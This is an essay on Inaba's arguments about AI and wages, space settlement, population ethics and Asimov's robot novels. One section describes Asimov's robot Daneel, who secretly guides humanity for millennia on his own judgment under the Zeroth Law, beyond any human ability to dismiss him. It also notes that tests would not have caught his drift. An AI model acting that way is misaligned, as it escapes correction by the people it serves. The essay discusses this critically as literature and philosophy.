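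A defender of free trade could correctly reply that an hourly wage of 10 yen still buys five meals, as many as the human could have cooked alone, or ten reports instead of one. But the example leaves out ingredients, electricity and housing. AI also needs land and power, and its owners will bid for them. If a room costs 50,000 yen a month, the human would have to work 5,000 hours a month to pay for it, but a month has only about 730 hours.

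Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some trade worth making, but not that the trader can live on the proceeds. Something like this happened to working horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark remarks in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that after engines arrived, there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it didn't cover their feed.

The assumption of unlimited AI at a constant price is extreme, because computers need chips and electricity, which take time to produce. If AI were scarce enough to sell for 100,000 yen an hour, the same human could earn up to 10,000 yen an hour. Wages would then depend more on how quickly people could build more AI than on how clever it was.

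The formula also shows where to look for an answer to Inaba's question. If AI cannot supply something at all, its output a is zero and the ceiling disappears. Some customers specifically want a human. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still pay to watch human grandmasters. Legislatures can also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judgeships. Natural persons might even become the performers in someone else's theme park, which would reverse Inaba's suggestion. But only a few chess players make a good living from the game, and any such job needs customers with money to spend.

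For most people, income would therefore depend on what they owned. Suppose that 20 yen of the 100 yen charged for each AI hour goes to the machine's owner as a return on investment. Someone who wanted 3 million yen a year would need about 17 machines running day and night. Someone with no machines who worked 2,000 hours a year at 10 yen an hour would earn 20,000 yen. Like Egan's Copies, natural persons would need a large enough fund to live comfortably and would be desperate without one.

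Inaba's other economic writing is also relevant, even where it isn't about AI. In *不平等との闘い* (*The Struggle Against Inequality*, 2016), he traces arguments about inequality from Rousseau to Thomas Piketty, the French economist best known for his work on concentrated wealth. Such wealth matters more when labor earns little, because most people have no asset besides their labor. In an earlier introduction to economics, *経済学という教養* (2004), Inaba blamed weak demand for Japan's long slump and favored looser monetary policy. Looser policy can restore jobs when people are spending too little, but it wouldn't raise the 10-yen ceiling. Governments would have to give people either a regular income, as Inoue has proposed for the age of AI, or a share of the capital.

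Inaba's ethics would make the second option harder. If person-like robots must be freed once they have repaid their cost, nobody can live indefinitely on the robots' earnings. Natural persons could still own and rent out land, simpler machines and the computers that run software people. But on Inaba's liberal premise, freed robots and software people would have the same right to buy property, and much higher incomes to buy it with.

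## Space settlement and humanity's successors: arguments from physics and fiction

Inaba doubts that many natural persons who could not compete with machines on Earth would start again in space, or that people with bodies like ours could go very far. His reasons are population trends, cost and the speed of light. He turns to science fiction to consider who might go instead.

### Why most people would stay

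In the 1970s the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed housing people in large artificial habitats near Earth because he feared the planet would run out of room. Inaba replies that population growth has slowed sharply, and he expects it nearly to stop during this century or the next unless people start living much longer. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. Inaba also does not think wealth from asteroids would restart growth. New farmland used to lead to more children, but in societies where birth rates have fallen, people spend extra wealth on better living standards and education.

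Sending people is also expensive because they need air, food, radiation shielding and fuel for the trip home. In his Kochi lecture, Inaba saw little benefit to justify the expense, since simple robots can do the science and no resource would be worth the cost of bringing it to Earth. He suggested that crewed spaceflight might end up as an impractical luxury, a verdict he also reports on fully autonomous robots. By 2022 he allowed that some rare metals might be cheaper to mine from asteroids than from very deep mines on Earth, but asteroid mining would require machines more than a settlement.

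Settlers far from Earth would also lose real-time contact with everyone else. Light from Earth takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so conversation with people on the Moon is awkward, and contact with people on Mars is limited to recorded messages. Inaba therefore puts the limit of a real-time networked society at about the Moon's orbit. O'Neill wrote before the internet and had no reason to count this as a drawback.

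The limit makes it hard to find a good place for a colony. Inaba favors a hollowed-out asteroid, because the rock blocks radiation and the residents can mine it. Leaving the asteroid in its own orbit avoids the cost of moving it but isolates the residents. Towing it to the Moon's distance from Earth keeps them part of Earth's society, but this is very expensive and there are few stable positions for it. In either case the ore runs out after some decades, or a few centuries at most, and the residents then need another export or another asteroid.

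A distant colony might also fail to reproduce Earth's air, water and microbes closely enough, and its people might then alter their bodies to suit the environment they could maintain. Over thousands of years, the divergence Inaba described in Kyoto could leave groups of humans unable to have children together or breathe the same air. He concludes that if humans want to keep roughly their present bodies, they should go into space only to explore and extract resources.

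### Who could reach the stars

At 3% of the speed of light, a ship would take about 330 years to reach a star ten light-years away. If its crew were ordinary humans, the ship would have to be a colony itself, and their descendants would finish the journey with no chance to turn back or call for help. People who lived ten times as long could make the trip themselves, but they would already be posthuman.

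A small robot probe avoids most of these problems. It needs no life support or fuel for a return journey, and a launcher at home can bring it up to speed. Answers from Earth would take years to arrive, so the probe has to make its own decisions, but Inaba thinks modest autonomy is enough for studying stars and planets. The only task he finds that calls for a person-like robot is meeting intelligent life. From light-years away, astronomers could probably detect a civilization that used radio but not one without industry, so a probe might land and encounter such a civilization unprepared, though he considers this unlikely. In the Kochi lecture, Inaba says he would send a probe to look for intelligent life only if observers on Earth had already found a strong candidate.

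A mission's value would explain why someone wants a robot that counts as a person, but it wouldn't weaken Inaba's objection to making such a robot for the mission and forcing it to go. He does expect robot volunteers to be easier to find than human ones, since robots could switch bodies and survive harsher conditions.

Inaba returns to Egan's *Diaspora* for a picture of star travel by volunteers. The novel has three kinds of people: "fleshers" have biological bodies, "gleisners" are minds in robot bodies, and "citizens" live as software in computers called polises. After a burst of gamma rays devastates the fleshers, the citizens set out to learn why their physics failed to predict it. They put a copy of an entire polis on each of a thousand ships, which fly automatically and wake the citizens only on finding something interesting. Inaba (2023) explains in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State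 of Space Science Fiction* that writers like this arrangement because a ship with no bodies aboard can weigh about as much as one living human, and a traveler can go home as a radio message. Science fiction writers used to send unchanged humans out to meet aliens, but Inaba observes that many now expect the travelers themselves to become the aliens.

Software people could travel long distances more easily than humans with bodies, but would find it harder to hold conversations over them. Egan's citizens think up to hundreds of times faster than fleshers. For a mind running at a hundred times human speed (this calculation is not Inaba's), the 2.6-second round trip of a signal to the Moon would feel like more than four minutes. For the delay to feel like 2.6 seconds, the other mind would have to be within about 3,800 kilometers, less than the width of the Earth. Fast minds would have to slow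 down for long-distance conversation, or they would drift into separate societies even on one planet.

### Ohba's objections

In a 2021 research note, Inaba described *Introduction to Space Ethics* as rather skeptical about space settlement. He expected intelligent machines to take the lead in exploration and mining. Hirotsugu Ohba, reviewing the book, objected that it relied too heavily on liberalism. He argued that liberal states are never only liberal, and that nationalism has driven their space programs while liberalism may have held them back.

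Ohba is clearly right about exploration, since the United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. The argument is less convincing for settlement, since the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972 and a government can plant a flag without leaving anyone there. Antarctica is a closer comparison. Argentina sent families to its Esperanza base to strengthen a territorial claim, and a woman gave birth there in 1978, yet the base still depends on outside supplies. Inaba describes a similar possibility, in which a research or mining base slowly becomes a colony as its staff stay longer and raise children. Governments could fund the beginning of such a colony out of national rivalry, but they might not keep funding it for centuries.

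Ohba also points out that liberalism restrains governments but leaves private citizens free, so companies and enthusiasts might settle space even if states did not. Inaba comes close to this view in his 2022 note, where he writes that settlement, if it happens at all, will probably happen piecemeal, through local groups and businesses pursuing their own interests. That makes more pressing Ohba's further worry that the first arrivals could set rules that favor themselves, harm latecomers and perhaps endanger people on Earth. Inaba says in the 2014 paper that new states in space would pose a hard problem for international law, but he doesn't try to solve it.

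Finally, Ohba suspects that liberalism will not last forever. On a spacecraft, one person can kill everyone by making a hole in the hull, so settlers may not be able to allow the freedoms people have on Earth. Inaba had seen the problem, since the National Diet Library's catalog summary describes the book as an inquiry into whether space development will force changes in liberalism. He could reply that he is asking what liberals may permit today, and that his answer doesn't depend on liberalism surviving in every space settlement. That reply works for adults who choose to leave. But their children would grow up under whatever rules a fragile habitat required, without having chosen to live there, and a liberal deciding today has to take them into account.

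### Survival as a reason to leave

People often defend space settlement as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth. Inaba examines the idea in the 2022 note *巨大事故，グローバル災害と人類の未来* ("Giant Accidents, Global Disasters and the Future of Humanity"). He begins with the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in large systems with complex, tight connections, small faults will sooner or later spread in unforeseen ways. Societies usually cope by learning from accidents and insuring against them. Inaba points out that if a disaster threatens everyone, there may be no second chance to learn. Insurance also fails, because it requires unharmed people to pay the victims and a working economy in which to spend the money. He recommends stockpiling food and other useful goods, with each generation saving for later ones.

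If space colonies were self-sufficient, a disaster across Earth would not reach all of humanity. The colonies couldn't take in refugees, since moving billions of people might take a century, but a colony of a million could preserve humanity's knowledge. Inaba suggests that "the survival of humanity" may most clearly mean that a community somewhere carries on its accumulated culture and knowledge.

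Inaba can't find anyone with a strong enough reason to pay for space settlement. The disaster it would guard against will probably not happen in the lifetime of anyone now alive, and humanity as a whole doesn't make decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer to such risks is a "singleton", a body able to decide for the whole world. None exists, and one that founded distant colonies would probably lose control of them because of communication delays. In a footnote, Inaba says he would rather let a few selfish people run ahead of the rest (抜け駆け) than wait for a legitimate world authority, provided that somebody saves the seeds of civilization. He compares this attitude to that of an ecologist or keeper who wants a species to flourish and doesn't insist on its consent. This position is uncomfortable for a liberal, and it is much like the one Asimov's robots end up in.

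### Asimov's hidden guardians

Asimov's Three Laws require a robot to protect human beings, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. In his early stories, as Inaba describes them, robots are finished products, and odd behavior is a sign of a fault. The later robots learn, and they begin to ask what protecting human beings involves and who counts as human. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two of them, Daneel and Giskard, arrive at the Zeroth Law, which overrides the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Giskard recognizes that this law is difficult to apply, because a robot can see a human being in danger but "humanity" is an abstraction. The robots must therefore judge for themselves what would harm it.

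Asimov's robots conclude that they may have to manage people for their own good, but also that people who rely on robots grow weak, which is itself a harm. So the robots withdraw to let humans develop on their own. Because they can't accept the risk of human extinction either, Daneel stays in hiding for 20,000 years and intervenes when he thinks he must. This explains why the Galactic Empire of Asimov's *Foundation* novels contains no robots. It also leaves people with no way to dismiss their guardian. Inaba calls the combined story "self-deceptive and self-suppressed posthuman sci-fi", because its humans believe they run their own history while robots who have become nearly human secretly guide it.

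Inaba connects the Zeroth Law to current debates about superintelligence and the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might grow beyond human control. As a young writer, Asimov dismissed the fear of being ruled by machines as a "Frankenstein complex". Inaba thinks he returned to that fear more seriously through the robot Daneel. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns about machines that fulfill the letter of an instruction but defeat its purpose. Daneel does nearly the opposite by setting aside the letter of the First Law to serve what he takes to be its purpose. Factory tests would have found nothing wrong with him, because he reached the Zeroth Law only after long experience.

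Bostrom thinks the dangers of AI also call for a singleton. In the 2022 note, Inaba defends him against the charge of recommending dictatorship, since a singleton could be liberal and democratic. Inaba is less sure that such a centralized body would keep the freedom and imagination that the organizational theorist Karl Weick considers essential to preventing accidents.

### Three futures and the size of the population

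Asimov's robot novels offer three futures. In the first, the long-lived "spacers" would colonize the galaxy with robots. In the second, the short-lived "settlers" would colonize it without robots, which is what happens in the story. In the third, at most about 10,000 people on the planet Solaria withdraw into a perfectly controlled and comfortable life.

Inaba thinks the contest between spacers and settlers in Asimov's novels matters less once robots can learn and create. He sees no serious problem if biological humans decline and creative robots carry on. He thinks the deeper choice is between expanding and withdrawing, and he complains that Asimov rejects the withdrawn world of Solaria almost without argument. Psychohistory, the novels' mathematics for predicting history, needs a large population, but Inaba doubts that it needs a quadrillion people. The rulers of 10,000 people could instead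 deal with each person individually.

He then restates the choice in utilitarian terms. Average utilitarians want the greatest welfare per individual, and total utilitarians want the greatest total welfare. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, except for the two population sizes.

| | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaria | 10 thousand | 10 | 100 thousand |
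| Empire | 1 quadrillion | 6 | 6 quadrillion |
| Empire with more innovation | 1 quadrillion | 11 | 11 quadrillion |

If average welfare in the Empire is 6, an average utilitarian chooses Solaria and a total utilitarian chooses the Empire. Inaba argues that a larger population, spread across varied environments, would produce more art, discoveries and inventions, and that in the long run these would raise average welfare too. If they raise it to 11, both utilitarians choose the Empire.

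As the example shows, Inaba's conclusion gives an average utilitarian a good reason to want a large population without giving up the average view. It is therefore not an argument for total over average utilitarianism, though Inaba says it might be read as one. To argue for the total view, he would have to show that the Empire is better even at 6, and innovation has no bearing on that. He would also have to accept that a total utilitarian prefers the Empire at any welfare above one ten-billionth of a point per person. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this kind of result famous, called it the repugnant conclusion.

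Distance also weakens the appeal to innovation. Asimov's Empire has about 25 million inhabited worlds, so a quadrillion people would average 40 million per world. If those worlds were spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light-years wide and 1,000 thick, only about thirteen of them, with half a billion people, would lie within 100 light-years of a typical planet. News of an invention from anywhere else would take more than a century to arrive. The Empire would eventually benefit from all its inventors, but by then many worlds would have made the same inventions themselves. An improvement designed for people who live in a vacuum might also be useless to everyone else.

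### The case against Galaxia

At the end of *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel proposes to merge all humanity into a single mind called Galaxia. This would give the Zeroth Law something definite to protect. He leaves the decision to Trevize, who values individuality but chooses Galaxia anyway because he fears that humans will one day have to compete with intelligent beings from other galaxies.

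Inaba first considers how a utilitarian could defend the choice. Parfit argued that a person is made up of connected experiences, with no indivisible self behind them. If so, a merger that kept all those experiences might destroy nothing of value, and Galaxia would feel everyone's pleasures together. But Inaba thinks Trevize is wrong. Contact with aliens is very unlikely, and the distances involved would limit it to little more than an exchange of information. Inaba notes elsewhere that decades of searching have found no aliens, though skeptics can't prove that none exist. A utilitarian also has to count the welfare of aliens, so preparing humanity to defeat them repeats the prejudice that Asimov criticized in the spacers.

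Inaba's main objection is that a merged humanity like Galaxia would lose its diversity. Here he values diversity as a utilitarian could, for the discoveries and happiness it produces rather than for its own sake. This assumes that Galaxia would have fewer new ideas than separate people do. A defender could deny that, since a mind that kept everyone's memories might combine ideas very well. Perrow's work on accidents supplies a better argument. Galaxia would be so tightly connected that a serious mistake would reach everyone at once, and nobody would be outside it to notice or correct the mistake.

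In Miyazaki's manga of *Nausicaä*, the heroine refuses a comparable plan. Long before the story begins, scientists engineered a toxic forest to clean a poisoned world and altered human beings to live beside it. The altered people could not survive in the clean air to come, so the scientists also stored the eggs of a gentler humanity to inherit the world, which Nausicaä destroys. The engineered people have no duty to follow the plan that produced them, much as Inaba thinks a robot's origin gives its maker no right to send it on a mission. His *Reading Nausicaä* compares the manga closely with the film, which lacks this ending. Masato Hase, in *アニメーションという思想*, respects the book as philosophy but finds it odd as a study of entertainment, because Inaba compares only story, dialogue and message. This objection matters less for the topic of engineered life, because that is part of the story.

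Galaxia could not exist without faster-than-light communication. The most that people could build is Gaia, a merged mind on a single planet, which Inaba thinks would differ little from Solaria. This leads him to give more weight to one reason for leaving Earth. He had treated the loss of real-time communication as the great drawback of living in space. But if the network on Earth became a totalitarian society that crushed individuality, even with good intentions, some people might leave precisely to get out of its real-time reach. Inaba traces this qualification to *Do We Need a Galactic Empire?* and adds that all the old difficulties of living in space remain.

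A government that controlled everyone would also control the launch sites, so people would need to leave before its control was complete, when the danger was still easy to doubt. They might not find much freedom in space. In a habitat like the one Ohba describes, where a single hole can kill everyone, settlers would have good reason to watch one another closely.
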